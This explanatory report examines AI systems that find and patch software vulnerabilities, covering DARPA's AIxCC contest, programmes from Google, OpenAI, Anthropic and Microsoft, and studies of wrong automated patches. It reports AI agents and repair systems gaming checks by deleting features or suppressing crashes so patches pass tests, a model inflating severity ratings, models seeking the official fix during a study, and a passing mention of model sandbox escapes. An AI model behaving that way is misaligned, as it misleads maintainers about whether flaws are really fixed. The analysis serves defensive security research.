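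The clearest example of an engineering fault affecting a team's score is 42-b3yond-6ug, which placed sixth. It triggered 41 flaws, only two fewer than the winner, Team Atlanta, but lost most of its patch points because of a bug in the code that submitted its patches. Even Team Atlanta's system silently failed on every task drawn from Apache POI, a Java library for Office documents. Team Atlanta wrote that the contest had required "extreme engineering reliability", and its leader recalled finding a serious fault six hours before the submission deadline.

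Zhang and many of the coauthors belonged to the winner, Team Atlanta, although members of two rival teams and the organisers also contributed. They don't especially flatter the winner's techniques, which makes their explanation more believable. But they had incomplete logs and describe the causes of the breakdowns as likely hypotheses. Nobody has run the seven designs under equal conditions, so the scores can't show which one is best at finding flaws. The ban on human help also made small faults far more damaging than in ordinary use, where an engineer could have cleared a full disk and restarted the system.

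### What the language models added

Zhang and colleagues tested how hard the planted flaws were to find by running ordinary fuzzers in parallel, without any language model, for up to six hours per harness on 16 cores. In three runs, the fuzzers found 34 of the 63 flaws, including 30 of the 40 in C but only 4 of the 23 in Java. The Java flaws often needed elaborately structured inputs, and many made the program hang or run out of memory, which fuzzers handle poorly.

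The experiment used only 8,906 core-hours in total, about half of what Team Atlanta planned for a single task. It was also easier than the contest, because the researchers fuzzed only harnesses that they knew could reach a planted flaw. The organisers had made some flaws easy to trigger so that the tasks would test patching instead. The total of 34 therefore reflects the choice of flaws as well as the strength of fuzzing. Still, Zhang and colleagues estimate that a system that reliably applied such standard methods, with a simple patching agent, would have finished in the top three.

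The contest systems found another 22 flaws that the fuzzers had missed, eight in C and 14 in Java. Fifteen of these were in code-change tasks, which gave the system a rough location to search. The changes with planted flaws were short, between 163 and 1,407 lines, so a language model could read one and write an input aimed at it. Language models also helped when an input had to be a valid spreadsheet or PDF, go through decompression, or match a text pattern before it could reach the flaw.

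These finds probably were due to the models. Trail of Bits, Theori and the fourth-placed team had added little besides the models to basic fuzzing, and all three found several flaws that fuzzing alone missed. Two teams also used directed fuzzing, which steers a fuzzer towards chosen code, but it found no code-change flaws that the other teams had missed.

Both the fuzzers and the contest systems missed the same seven flaws. Two were the curl flaws that lay behind cryptographic steps. Most of the others were in one harness for PDFBox, a Java library for PDF files. A flaw near the start of the program repeatedly made it hang, so the fuzzer rarely reached the deeper ones. A system could have temporarily patched the first flaw and continued fuzzing, but none tried this.

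These were limits of mid-2025 models, such as Claude Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o3, and newer models are much stronger. The problems with disks, builds and sanitizers depend less on the model, although agents may eventually handle more of that work too.

### What ordinary projects lack

The 86% does not estimate the share of real flaws that such a system would find in a typical project. The organisers modelled most of the flaws on past bugs but wrote them by hand, so that no language model could have seen the answers. Each flaw had to be reachable through a supplied harness. The real flaws left in a well-fuzzed project are those that years of fuzzing have missed, and many may be in code that no harness reaches.

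The scored tasks also came with harnesses, which saved the systems much of the preparatory work. The organisers included five tasks without harnesses but did not score them. All the tasks came in the OSS-Fuzz format, and Theori says that only this packaging made it possible to build so many different projects automatically. Developers of a project outside OSS-Fuzz would first have to write their own build instructions and harnesses, or find an agent that could.

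Computing costs are another obstacle to using these systems outside the contest. The teams could use hundreds of dollars' worth of cloud computing on each task, while a volunteer maintainer may have one machine and no budget. DARPA required the finalists to publish their systems as open source, and Trail of Bits released a version of Buttercup that runs on a laptop. But Chin, Kim and colleagues found in *OSS-CRS* (2026) that all seven published systems were largely unusable outside their original teams, because each depended on contest infrastructure that no longer existed.

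OSS-CRS is their attempt to fix this with a common framework for running the systems elsewhere. In April 2026, *From AIxCC to OpenSSF* (Diecks, 2026) announced that OpenSSF was adopting it. Later that month, according to OpenSSF's *Meeting Notes* (2026), the developers had integrated the bug-finding parts of all the finalists' systems but still had real-world deployment to do. In July, after a bug-finding campaign, OpenSSF noted that the framework still couldn't choose its own targets, resume an interrupted campaign or carry knowledge from one project to another.

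### From planted flaws to real ones

DARPA set aside another $1.4 million, up to $200,000 per team, for finalists who used their systems on important real software. Cybersecurity Dive reports that by the end of the programme in March 2026, the teams had found 83 vulnerabilities in more than 30 projects, including Android, Linux and the database engine SQLite. DARPA paid out $830,000, an average of $10,000 per vulnerability. The $10,000 is prize money, not a measured cost, but it is a better guide than the $152 figure to what DARPA would pay for a useful result.

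The programme shows that the systems can find flaws that nobody planted, but it does not show that they can work unattended. The teams had to adapt them to accept a wider range of inputs and produce readable reports. Trail of Bits built an entirely new system for medical device software, which often comes only in compiled form. Its work with the US health department has fixed many vulnerabilities, but most operators of critical infrastructure have been slow to adopt the technology. Theori had signed agreements with fewer than five operators, which it blamed mainly on bureaucracy.

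Some teams have continued on their own. FuzzingBrain lists 62 vulnerabilities in 26 projects, of which maintainers have confirmed 43 and patched 36. Some of these may also be among DARPA's 83. Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (June 2026) reported 64 proposed code changes and 51 filed issues across 19 projects in the first week of a joint effort with OpenAI. Unlike the challenge, that effort did not test full automation, because dozens of engineers worked with maintainers and newer models.

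In September, DARPA chose Theori's commercial system, Xint, to examine messaging apps that the US military uses. According to the company's announcement, Business Wire's *DARPA Selects Xint.io to Research Source Code Vulnerabilities in Critical Messaging Applications* (2026), a one-hour scan had found three ways to crash the Android version of Signal, and Signal's maintainers then fixed them. By November, AI developers were running their own searches, which were far larger than anything in the contest. OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root* describes a single run on the Linux kernel that validated 948 vulnerabilities and generated patches for them, at a cost of $1.2 million in model fees.

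## What have the AI developers' own vulnerability hunters found?

Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft use AI systems to search real software for vulnerabilities. Their published totals range from a few dozen to tens of thousands, mostly because the companies count different things. Google has mainly reported fixes, while Anthropic starts from every suspected vulnerability its models flag. Microsoft lists CVEs, which anyone can look up by number in the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures catalogue.

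### Google's finder and its patcher

Big Sleep, the agent that Project Zero compared with a fuzzer on Chrome's JavaScript engine, is a joint project of Google DeepMind and Project Zero. Its first real-world vulnerability was an exploitable buffer overflow in the database engine SQLite, which it had found by November 2024, according to Google's *A summer of security*. ITPro's *Google’s Big Sleep AI model just found a zero-day vulnerability* reports that Google believed no AI agent had publicly found an unknown, exploitable memory-safety flaw in widely used software before. Other AI tools had already found other kinds of flaw.

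In July 2025, Google Cloud reported that Big Sleep and the company's threat-intelligence staff had identified a critical SQLite flaw that only attackers knew about, and had stopped them just before they could use it. Google refused to explain how, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Says AI Agent Thwarted Exploitation of Critical Vulnerability*. Because nobody outside the company can check how close the attack was or how much of the work the agent did, Project Zero's comparison is better evidence of what Big Sleep can do.

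CodeMender, a separate Google agent built on the company's Gemini models, writes patches. According to *Introducing CodeMender* (Popa and Flynn, 2025), it uses a debugger and a code search tool to look for the root cause, which may be far from where the program crashed. In one case, the crash report showed a buffer overflow, but the mistake was in how the program kept track of nested XML elements. The agent then drafts a patch and tests it, for example by fuzzing the new version or by running both versions on the same inputs and comparing the results. A second language model compares the old and new code and looks for behaviour that the patch changed by accident. If a check fails, the agent revises the patch. The second model's check does not prove that a patch is correct, and Google's researchers reviewed every patch before sending it to a project.

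By October 2025, six months into CodeMender's development, projects had accepted 72 of these fixes. CodeMender now also writes the patches that OSS-Fuzz attaches to its bug reports. Kilian and Ingram add that Google withholds these patches from projects that restrict AI-written code, but they give no newer total of accepted fixes.

CodeMender can also protect code against flaws that nobody has found yet. In C, a pointer is a memory address that doesn't record how much memory the program may use there. A compiler option called -fbounds-safety lets a programmer specify that amount, for instance by stating that a pointer leads to L bytes. The compiler then inserts a check wherever the program uses the pointer. If the heartbeat message had been annotated this way, the check would have stopped the program when it tried to copy 65,535 bytes from a 24-byte message, before it leaked anything, even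 though the programmer had forgotten to compare n with L.

CodeMender added these annotations to parts of libwebp, a widely used image library, and fixed the compiler errors and test failures they caused. In 2023, attackers had used a buffer overflow in libwebp to break into iPhones without the victim tapping anything. Popa and Flynn say the annotations would have made that flaw, and most other overflows in the annotated code, unexploitable "forever". That is true only while the project keeps compiling with the option. As with Rust, an attacker may still be able to crash the program, and bounds checks don't prevent other memory errors, such as using memory after the program has released it.

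### OpenAI's scanner for code changes

OpenAI's agent, Aardvark, began in 2025 as a private beta. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Aardvark*, the agent first reads a whole project and writes a threat model, which describes what the software must protect and where attackers could get in. It then checks each commit (a recorded change to the code) against the threat model and tries to trigger any suspected flaw in an isolated environment. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, drafts a patch for a person to review.

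In tests, OpenAI's Aardvark found 92% of the known and planted flaws in selected projects. OpenAI did not report how many flaws there were or how many false alarms Aardvark raised, so the result does not show how well it distinguishes flawed code from sound code.

In March 2026, OpenAI renamed the agent Codex Security and opened it to ChatGPT's Pro, business and education customers. OpenAI's *Codex Security now in research preview* reports that the agent scanned 1.2 million commits in 30 days and made 792 critical and 10,561 high-severity findings. It would be unwise to treat these 11,353 findings as confirmed flaws. They equal just under 1% of the commits scanned, and OpenAI had earlier estimated that only about 1.2% of commits introduce bugs. If both figures applied to the same code, about four in five bug-introducing commits would contain a serious vulnerability, which is hard to believe,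 although the samples differ and one commit can produce several findings. OpenAI also says that the rate of false positives fell by more than half during the beta, but without the starting rate, this doesn't show how many findings are still wrong.

The public record is much smaller. OpenAI counted 14 CVEs, two of which someone else also reported, though its list of examples contains 16 CVE numbers. Some are memory errors in the encryption library GnuTLS. Others are logic bugs, such as a way to bypass two-factor login in Gogs, a program for hosting code. *OpenAI open-sources Codex Security, but gates the scanner* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in July 2026 OpenAI published the source code of the scanner's command-line tool but still restricted access to the scanner itself.

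### Project Glasswing

Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview is a general-purpose model, but the company considered it too good at finding and exploiting flaws to release publicly. In April 2026, Anthropic launched Project Glasswing to give selected defenders a head start. Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing* names 11 launch partners, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software got access. Anthropic charged $25 per million tokens (word fragments) of input and $125 per million of output, but offered up to $100 million in credits. It also promised to donate $4 million to open-source security groups.

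On 22 May, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that its roughly 50 partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities, mostly in their own software. Cloudflare, which runs a large part of the web's infrastructure, had found 2,000 bugs and rated 400 of them high or critical. Mozilla had fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox. Anthropic did not say who had rated the 10,000 or how many the partners had confirmed. Companies such as Microsoft and Cisco can also patch their own products quietly, as Cornelißen's *Glasswing* (2026) points out, so outsiders can't reconstruct the total.

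In June, Anthropic extended the programme to about 150 more organisations in more than 15 countries, many of them in power, water, healthcare and hardware. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimates that, for most of the new partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Each partner had to meet security requirements before it got the model. Anthropic also planned to shift its help from finding flaws to disclosing and fixing them.

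In October 2026, Anthropic announced a service through which open-source projects can request free periodic scans (Anthropic, *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software*, 2026). The following month, the company released Mythos 5.2, which it says is better at finding vulnerabilities (Kovacs, *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*, 2026).

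### How severe are the findings?

Anthropic itself also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects with Mythos Preview. Anthropic reported that the model had found 23,019 candidate flaws by 22 May and rated 6,202 of them high or critical. Reviewers, mostly from six independent security firms, had checked 1,752 of these. About 9% were not real vulnerabilities, and another 28% were real but less severe than the model had estimated. The reviewers confirmed the other 1,094 (62%) as high or critical.

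Anthropic applied the 62% rate from the checked findings to all 6,202 findings and estimated that nearly 3,900 were serious flaws. This works only if the unchecked findings are like the checked ones. If reviewers started with the most convincing cases, the estimate is too high.

Maintainers seem to rate the flaws lower still. Cornelißen cites VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), which reports that Claude rated 91.5% of findings high or critical, while maintainers rated only 51.3% that way. According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), maintainers' ratings usually come from published advisories. The ratings therefore tend to leave out reports that maintainers dismissed or never answered, so the share of all findings that maintainers would consider high or critical could be below 51.3%.

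By 2 November, the external firms had reviewed 6,376 findings from Anthropic's scans and confirmed 94.2% as valid. VulnCheck doubts this figure, partly because the maintainers of curl, the download tool, rejected 19 of 34 reports from Anthropic's scanner. They rated six others as low-severity vulnerabilities and had yet to assess the remaining nine. But the 94.2% covers only findings that a firm has reviewed, whereas VulnCheck says that the scanner leaves validation to the maintainers. The curl result is a reason for caution about the roughly 31,600 candidates that no firm has reviewed. Cornelißen notes that VulnCheck sells vulnerability data, which may partly explain its sharp tone.

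### Microsoft's auditors, debaters and provers

In May 2026, Microsoft presented a system codenamed MDASH. Several of its developers came from Team Atlanta, the winner of DARPA's challenge. Microsoft's engineers use MDASH on Windows and Azure, and a small group of customers has access to a private preview. More than 100 specialised agents, running on several different models, work in the five stages that Microsoft's *Defense at AI speed* (2026) sets out:

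1. **Prepare:** the system indexes the code and studies past changes to work out where an attacker could get in.
2. **Scan:** auditor agents examine likely places and write down each suspected flaw with the evidence for it.
3. **Validate:** other agents argue for and against the claim that an attacker could reach and exploit the flaw. If they can't refute it, the system becomes more confident in it.
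4. **Dedupe:** the system merges findings that describe the same flaw.
5. **Prove:** where the type of bug allows, an agent builds an input that triggers the flaw and runs it.

One vulnerability was in the Windows service that sets up encrypted network connections. When the service copied a record containing the address of a 16-byte block of memory, it copied the address but not the block. Both records then pointed to the same block, so the service later released it twice, once for each record. Releasing memory twice can let an attacker take control of a program. In this case, an attacker could do it with two network packets and no password if the computer accepted such connections, as many VPN servers do.

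The bug involved code in six files. The best evidence for it was elsewhere in the same program, where the programmers had followed a similar copy with the step missing here. Microsoft argues that a single model would tend to miss such a bug, because an agent has to compare the two places to notice it.

Microsoft credited MDASH with 16 CVEs in Windows in May, four of them critical. Microsoft's *Beyond the benchmark* (2026) reported ten more in June. The advisories are public, so anyone can confirm that Microsoft acknowledged and patched these flaws. But Microsoft both ran the search and publishes the advisories, and the Windows source code is private, so outsiders can't tell how many false alarms its engineers had to discard.

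To estimate how much MDASH misses, Microsoft ran it on a private driver with 21 planted flaws. MDASH found all 21 and raised no false alarms. On old versions of two Windows components, it found 96% of 28 known flaws in one and all seven in the other. The models may have been trained on public advisories describing some of these known flaws. Microsoft also cautions that the result doesn't predict how many future bugs MDASH will find.

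The system's score on CyberGym, a public benchmark of 1,507 past vulnerabilities, rose from 88.45% in May to 96.5% in June. Each task provides the vulnerable code and a description of the flaw, so the benchmark mostly measures whether a system can reproduce a known flaw. The June score also counts crashes caused by flaws other than the intended one, which may explain some of the rise.

In 34 of the 52 failures, MDASH could not build a working input, often because the program expected a complicated format such as a font or a PDF. In another ten, the agents meant to filter out false alarms rejected the real flaw. A strict filter saves reviewers time but also discards some real bugs.

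### The programmes compared

| Programme and period | Raw findings | Confirmed flaws | Fixes accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Big Sleep, Chrome's JavaScript engine only, April–September 2026 | 441 | no separate figure | 45 |
| CodeMender, to October 2025 | not applicable | not applicable | 72 |
| Codex Security, 30 days to March 2026 | 11,353 rated high or critical | no figure | no figure |
| Glasswing partners, to May 2026 | more than 10,000 rated high or critical | no figure | no total |
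| Anthropic's open-source scans, to 2 November 2026 | 37,966 | 6,009 | 629 |
| MDASH on Windows, May–June 2026 | no figure | 26 | 26 |

These numbers are not a sound basis for ranking the programmes. Anthropic's 37,966 includes every distinct crash or hypothesis before anyone has checked it. Its 6,009 confirmed flaws include some that were already known and some that maintainers don't intend to fix. Microsoft's 26 out of 26 looks perfect because the table doesn't count the findings MDASH discarded. In the pilot by GitHub and Microsoft, which also used MDASH, only a small fraction of the raw findings became reports. Anthropic's programme is the easiest to criticise because Anthropic has published the most complete data on what happens between suspecting a flaw and fixing it.

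Outsiders can check far fewer flaws than the companies report. The 11,353 findings from Codex Security and the 10,000 from the Glasswing partners are the companies' own counts. VulnCheck has used public records to trace 442 CVEs to Anthropic, and attackers have exploited two of them. One of the two, a critical flaw in the publishing software Ghost, let anyone read its database without logging in. Anthropic counts 230 CVEs, probably because VulnCheck also includes flaws credited to the company outside its disclosure programme. Anthropic's dashboard names about 95 of the 230, since many of the others are still in the period when maintainers can prepare a fix in private. The 95 include a flaw in the encryption library wolfSSL that would have let an attacker forge the certificate of a bank's website.

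When Anthropic can't yet describe a flaw publicly, it publishes a hash of its report, a fingerprint that changes completely if anyone alters a single character. Once Anthropic releases the report, anyone can recompute the hash and confirm that the text hasn't changed since the hash was published. The text includes Claude's original severity rating, so Anthropic can't quietly lower an inflated rating later. The hash doesn't show that the flaw is real.

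## How often is an automatically written patch wrong?

A project can accept a patch that doesn't work. Researchers call a patch plausible if it passes every automatic check its makers run, and correct if it removes the underlying defect and leaves intended behaviour unchanged. A heartbeat patch that drops only messages with n above 1,000 is plausible if the checks send just the original attack and one valid "hello", but it is not correct.

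An automatic repair system drafts a patch, runs the checks and tries again if any fail. Wrong patches get through because this process selects for patches that pass, and some pass without repairing the defect. Researchers call this overfitting, a term from statistics for when a model fits the data it was built on but fails on new data.

Retrying after a patch fails the checks does not solve the problem of wrong patches that pass them. Suppose that each draft has a 40% chance of being correct, a 20% chance of being wrong but plausible, meaning that it passes the checks, and a 40% chance of failing them. With one attempt at each of 100 flaws, a system gets about 40 correct patches and 20 wrong but plausible ones. With up to three attempts per flaw, it gets plausible patches for about 94 flaws, and about 31 of those patches are wrong. In both cases, a third of the plausible patches are wrong.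 Retries can do a little better than this because error messages may help a language model identify the defect, but the messages contain no information about behaviour that the checks don't cover.

### GenProg and the deleted features

GenProg, a prominent repair system of the early 2010s, edited a program at random, kept the versions that passed the most tests, then combined and edited those. It could delete code or copy it from elsewhere in the same program. Its developers reported repairs for 55 of 105 defects in real C programs, including PHP and the image library libtiff.

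Qi, Long and colleagues (2015), in *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems*, examined the 414 patches behind that result. Only 110 gave the right output even on the tests GenProg had used. For libtiff, 73 of the 78 test scripts checked only whether the program reported a normal exit, not what it had done to the image. The PHP test script was written in PHP and ran on the patched version, so a patch that broke PHP badly enough to crash the script could count as a success.

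Only five of GenProg's 414 patches were correct, and they fixed two of the 105 "defects". Of those 105, 36 were deliberate changes to a program rather than bugs, but two out of 69 would still be a poor result.

Of the 110 plausible patches, 104 amounted to deleting functionality. Typically, only one test used the faulty feature, so GenProg could pass by removing it. One libtiff patch removed a badly written check for integer overflow, which reopened an old vulnerability that let remote attackers run code. Qi and colleagues also built Kali, a system that can only delete functionality. It produced plausible patches for 27 defects and correct ones for three, slightly better than GenProg.

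The researchers also corrected the test scripts, added tests that exposed the bad patches, and ran GenProg again. It produced 13 new patches, all wrong. After they added tests that exposed those too, GenProg produced no patches.

A second experiment from the same year measured overfitting more directly. In *Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?*, Smith, Barr and colleagues collected 998 faulty versions of six small programs from students in a beginners' course. Each program had two separate sets of tests, one written by the instructor and one generated mostly by an automatic tool. GenProg saw only the instructor's tests and found patches that passed them for about 60% of the programs it tried. On the other set, the median patch passed 75% of the tests, and the mean was 68.7%. If a program already passed most of its tests, GenProg was about as likely to break something as to fix it. Mature software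 is in that position, since it passes nearly all its tests before anyone finds the flaw.

The students overfitted too, and GenProg did no worse than they did. But the students were beginners writing programs of about 20 lines, so the comparison is weak evidence about professional developers.

*The Undecidability of Overfitting in Automated Program Repair* (2026) argues that no test suite can eliminate overfitting, because tests only partly substitute for a full specification. People therefore have to read a language model's plausible patches to learn how often they are wrong.

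### Experts read the competition patches

After DARPA's challenge, Zhang and colleagues tested two coding agents on the 63 planted flaws, giving them an input that triggered each flaw and the resulting crash report. The agents were Claude Code, version 1.0.88 from August 2025, and MultiRetrieval, a minimal agent that searches the code and drafts patches, running on the February 2025 version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Each agent had three runs per flaw, with up to three patches per run. A patch had to build, prevent the crash and pass the project's functional tests. Two experts then checked whether it was right.

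Claude Code produced plausible patches for 53 flaws, and 20 of them (38%) were wrong. MultiRetrieval produced 57, of which 26 (46%) were wrong.

The more accurate competition systems did better than the two agents. About 16% of Team Atlanta's patches and 21% of Trail of Bits' were wrong, though the comparison isn't exact because the teams chose which patches to submit. Shellphish had no wrong patches, which Zhang and colleagues attribute partly to strict filtering and to which flaws it happened to patch. Only 32% of Theori's patches and 23% of FuzzingBrain's were accurate, mostly because each system sent bursts of bad submissions on one or two tasks.

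Many of the wrong patches suppressed a crash without removing its cause. Several flaws in PDFBox, the Java library for PDF files, made the program loop forever. Agents often capped the number of iterations instead of fixing the fault that kept the loop from ending. The program stops hanging, but it may no longer open a legitimate file that needs more iterations.

Other patches blocked only one of the ways to trigger a flaw. In the photo library libexif, a pointer still referred to memory that the program had already freed. Agents patched the code that called the faulty memory function rather than the function itself, so any other code that calls it can run into the same problem.

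A patch can also remove the flaw but damage the program. One patch to the image library libavif produced wrong colours at the edges of pictures, because the colour conversion there depends on neighbouring pixels and the patch mishandled them. The project's tests did not cover this. In systemd, which manages services on most Linux computers, a patch removed a call that released memory, which introduced a memory leak.

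Some errors came from not knowing the project. Wireshark keeps two lengths for a packet, the one stated in the packet and the one the program has verified. Some patches relied on the stated length, which was also the mistake in the original heartbeat bug.

### Newer models on the same flaws

Language models have improved quickly at writing patches. Meta (2025) reports that Google's early attempt to repair fuzzing crashes with language models fixed 15% of them. For Team Atlanta's *Patching Vulnerabilities with Coding Agents in 2026* (2026), researchers at Georgia Tech ran ten combinations of agent and model on the same 63 flaws and reviewed all 630 results by hand. They used the versions current in February 2026.

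| | Flaws patched correctly, of 63 | Plausible patches that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 2025 | 33 | 38% |
| Weakest combination, February 2026 | about 36 | about 40% |
| Best combinations, February 2026 | about 45 | about 20% |

The 2025 result pools three runs, while each 2026 combination ran once, so the table may understate the progress. The model mattered more than the agent software, and the clearest jump was from Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6.

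Judging by its figures, the weakest combination produced a plausible patch for roughly 60 of the 63 flaws. An agent that receives the error messages and can try again will therefore nearly always pass the automatic checks, whether or not it has correctly diagnosed the defect.

Team Atlanta sorted the 145 wrong patches by cause, placing some in more than one group. The largest group, with 55 patches, changed how the program behaved. For example, several agents added a sensible check for a missing value but also made the function return early, which skipped later steps that the program needed. In 38 cases, the patch treated the symptom, for instance by enlarging a buffer when the error was a miscount by one. In 28, the check was in the right place but too weak. Fifteen patches used a value or function that the code shouldn't have trusted, and many agents again relied on Wireshark's stated packet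 length. In 15 cases, the whole approach was wrong. For a flaw in the logging library Log4j, many agents restricted a dangerous lookup feature to certain protocols when they should have switched it off. The reviewers could not agree about four patches.

As of December 2026, these models are several releases old, and the trend suggests that current ones would do better on the same flaws. The one large study of mid-2026 models tested them on harder flaws, and they did much worse.

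### The FLAWED study

In August 2026, a research group at the password-manager company 1Password published a paper on what it called "fix-like artifacts with embedded defects", or FLAWED. 1Password's *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* (2026) summarises the work. The group picked six vulnerabilities that each needed changes in several places to fix fully, including flaws in the Linux kernel, Chrome and the mail server Exim. Keith Hoodlet, a co-author, told Bressers (2026) in the interview *Half of the AI patches don't work with Keith Hoodlet* that the flaws had to be severe enough that a defender would be in a hurry, and less than two months old, so that the models could not have memorised the official fix.

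The models were ChatGPT-5.5 at medium effort and Claude Opus 4.8 at high effort. For each vulnerability, each model wrote 540 patches, 20 for each combination of nine prompts and three working environments. Some prompts contained deliberately wrong information about the cause or the repair. Of the 6,480 patches, the group discarded 400 because the model appeared to have looked for the official fix.

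| Outcome | Share of 6,080 patches |
|---|---|
| Fixed the vulnerability and changed nothing else of importance | 26.0% |
| Fixed it but wrongly changed the program's behaviour | 20.1% |
| Did not fix it | 49.3% |
| Fixed it but added a new vulnerability | 2.3% |
| Did not fix it and added a new vulnerability | 2.2% |

The last three figures come from TechRadar's *Shock horror — AI-generated security patches fall short*. The researchers had expected a success rate above 67%, but 31% of patches were clean with correct guidance and 15% with wrong guidance. More than a third of the patches that did fix the vulnerability were fragile because they blocked access to a dangerous operation but left it in place. For a flaw in Spring AI, a Java toolkit, both models often filtered certain characters out of the user's input before passing it to an unsafe evaluator, when the sound fix was to use a restricted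 evaluator. By 1Password's count, only 17% of all patches were robust fixes.

These percentages can't be compared with the 20–40% from the competition flaws. 1Password chose flaws that are hard to repair, misled the models in some prompts, and counted all the patches it analysed rather than only those that had passed a set of checks.

The grading also has serious problems. flyingpenguin's *Disinformation Pushed by 1Password* (2026), a furious blog post about the study, points out that the two models graded their own and each other's patches. According to the post, the paper reports that these grades matched the authors' review only 65.9% of the time. The graders also treated the maintainers' official fixes as correct, but the first official fix for the Linux flaw contained an error, which the maintainers soon corrected. The models reproduced that error in 248 patches, and the graders caught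 it in 24 of them.

Although the post's title calls the report false, its best evidence suggests that the patches were worse than reported. Adding the 224 missed errors would raise the share of patches with a new vulnerability from 4.5% to about 8%. Grading errors can also make patches look worse than they are. *I Tested Whether AI Can Fix Security Vulnerabilities. Well, It's Complicated* (2026), another test of five models, found that five of its security tests rejected valid repairs. Correcting those tests raised the models' success rates by 3 to 7 percentage points. The 26% therefore suggests that complicated repairs still often went wrong in mid-2026, but it is not a precise rate. 1Password has published all the patches so others can regrade them, and it acknowledges criticism that its settings may have held the models back.

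flyingpenguin also objects that the study has no human baseline. That is fair, and it applies to the competition studies as well. Maintainers certainly get repairs wrong: the Linux example is one case, and *Why Not Fix It Once and for All?* (2026) describes others, including a complete fix that came 18 days late and a patch whose faulty check created a new vulnerability. But nobody has given experienced developers the same flaws under the same conditions, so it is unclear how much worse the models are, if they are worse at all.

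### What each check misses

The heartbeat parser is simple enough that we can work out which faulty patches each check would catch. In the table, n is again the stated length of the content and L is the true length of the message. A correct patch drops any message where 19 + n is greater than L.

| Faulty patch | Original attack, n = 65,535 | Second attack, n = 500 | Old and new versions compared on valid messages | Proof that the parser never reads outside the message |
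|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drops messages with n above 1,000 | missed | caught | caught if a valid message is that long | caught |
| Drops every message | missed | missed | caught | missed |
| Forgets the padding and requires only that 3 + n is at most L | missed | missed | missed | missed |

The easiest way to improve patch testing is to try several different attacks. *P2Patch* (October 2026), which describes a repair system that keeps attacking its own patches, reports that in 41% of runs a patch that had blocked the first triggering input later failed against another input for the same flaw. Most of the finalists in DARPA's challenge tested against more inputs before submitting a patch than while writing it. Such tests can only catch problems that somebody has already found a way to trigger, and they don't detect patches that delete too much. While developing *PATCHISLAND*, Kim, Min and colleagues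 (2026) noticed that some of their agents produced patches quickly by removing a function or returning early, much as GenProg had. Because their system accepted the first plausible patch to arrive, they had to put the slower, more careful agents first in the queue.

Fuzzing a patched program can find attacks that nobody has thought of. It would expose the patch with the limit of 1,000 almost at once, because about one in 38 random bit flips to the "hello" message still makes the parser leak. Shellphish fuzzed each patched program for five minutes, which may be one reason it had no wrong patches. But FuzzingBrain also fuzzed its patches and had the lowest accuracy of the teams that Zhang and colleagues discuss. Fuzzing would also miss the wrong colours in libavif, because they don't make the program crash.

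Review by a second language model is one of the few automatic checks that can detect a missing feature or a badly chosen repair. Team Atlanta had a model choose among plausible patches from several agents, without telling it which were correct. The patches it chose were about as good as the best single agent's or better, and three candidates were usually enough. Correct patches tend to look simpler when compared with ones that pile up defensive checks. But if every candidate contains the same mistake, the model can't choose a correct patch. A reviewer that relies on a faulty reference has the same weakness, as when the FLAWED graders missed the Linux error.

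Comparing the old and new versions on the same inputs, as Google's CodeMender can do, is a good way to find accidental changes. But a patch is supposed to change something, so someone has to decide which differences are intended. For example, when n = 10 in the "hello" message, the old parser replies with five bytes of padding, and a correct patch makes it send no reply. The comparison flags this difference in the correct patch and finds none in the faulty patch, which doesn't account for the padding.

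Qi and colleagues noted in 2015 that repair systems can guarantee correct patches where specifications exist. The guarantee covers only what the specification covers, so requiring a proof of memory safety alone would rule out only the first faulty patch in the table. Requiring a proof of the fuller specification, which also defines when the parser must reply and with what, would rule out all three.

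### Wrong patches in a thousand

If projects accept 1,000 plausible patches without further review, they put 50 wrong patches into use at a 5% error rate, 200 at 20% and 400 at 40%. Reviewers reduce these numbers by rejecting wrong patches. Let e be the share of plausible patches that are wrong and c the share of wrong patches that reviewers catch. If reviewers never reject a correct patch, the share of accepted patches that are wrong is e(1 − c)/(1 − ec).

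| Wrong before review | Wrong per 1,000 accepted, no review | Reviewers catch half | Reviewers catch 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50 | 26 | 10 |
| 20% | 200 | 111 | 48 |
| 40% | 400 | 250 | 118 |

The two catch rates are assumptions, since none of these studies measured how many wrong patches a maintainer notices. The studies also didn't find an error rate near 5% across a large and varied set of flaws. The best agents in early 2026 had an error rate of 20%. At that rate, even if a reviewer caught four out of five wrong patches, about one in every 21 accepted patches would be wrong.

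Reviewing patches also costs far more than generating them. The experts who worked with Zhang and colleagues needed about one person-week for each agent, or roughly 45 minutes per flaw with a plausible patch, while the model fees were $120 for Claude Code and $222 for MultiRetrieval. If 20% of patches are wrong and reviewers catch 80% of those, they would have to read about 1,190 patches to accept 1,000. At the same pace, that would take around 22 person-weeks, while generating the patches would cost perhaps $3,000. Maintainers who know their own code may be faster, but they would have to fit the reviews around their other work.

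Some wrong patches are more harmful than others. A patch that changes a program's behaviour may still have fixed the vulnerability, and users will often notice the change and complain. An incomplete security fix prompts no such complaints, so the maintainers close the report and stop looking, while the published patch shows attackers roughly where the flaw is.

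## Why do so many reported bugs remain unpatched?

Most flaws that AI systems report have no patch. A model can report a suspected flaw in minutes, but people do most of the work that follows.

Daniel Stenberg, who leads development of the download tool curl, describes how the project handles suspected flaws in *From suspicion to published curl CVE* (2025). The person who finds a suspected flaw reports it in a private tracker that only they and curl's seven-person security team can see. Someone usually answers within an hour. Several team members then spend hours or days working out whether the flaw is real. If it is, they agree on a severity with the reporter and write a first patch, which also helps them check that they have understood the problem.

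The maintainers then have to publish a release that contains the patch. If they still support older versions, they also have to copy the patch into those (backporting). Users remain exposed to the bug until they install a fixed version.

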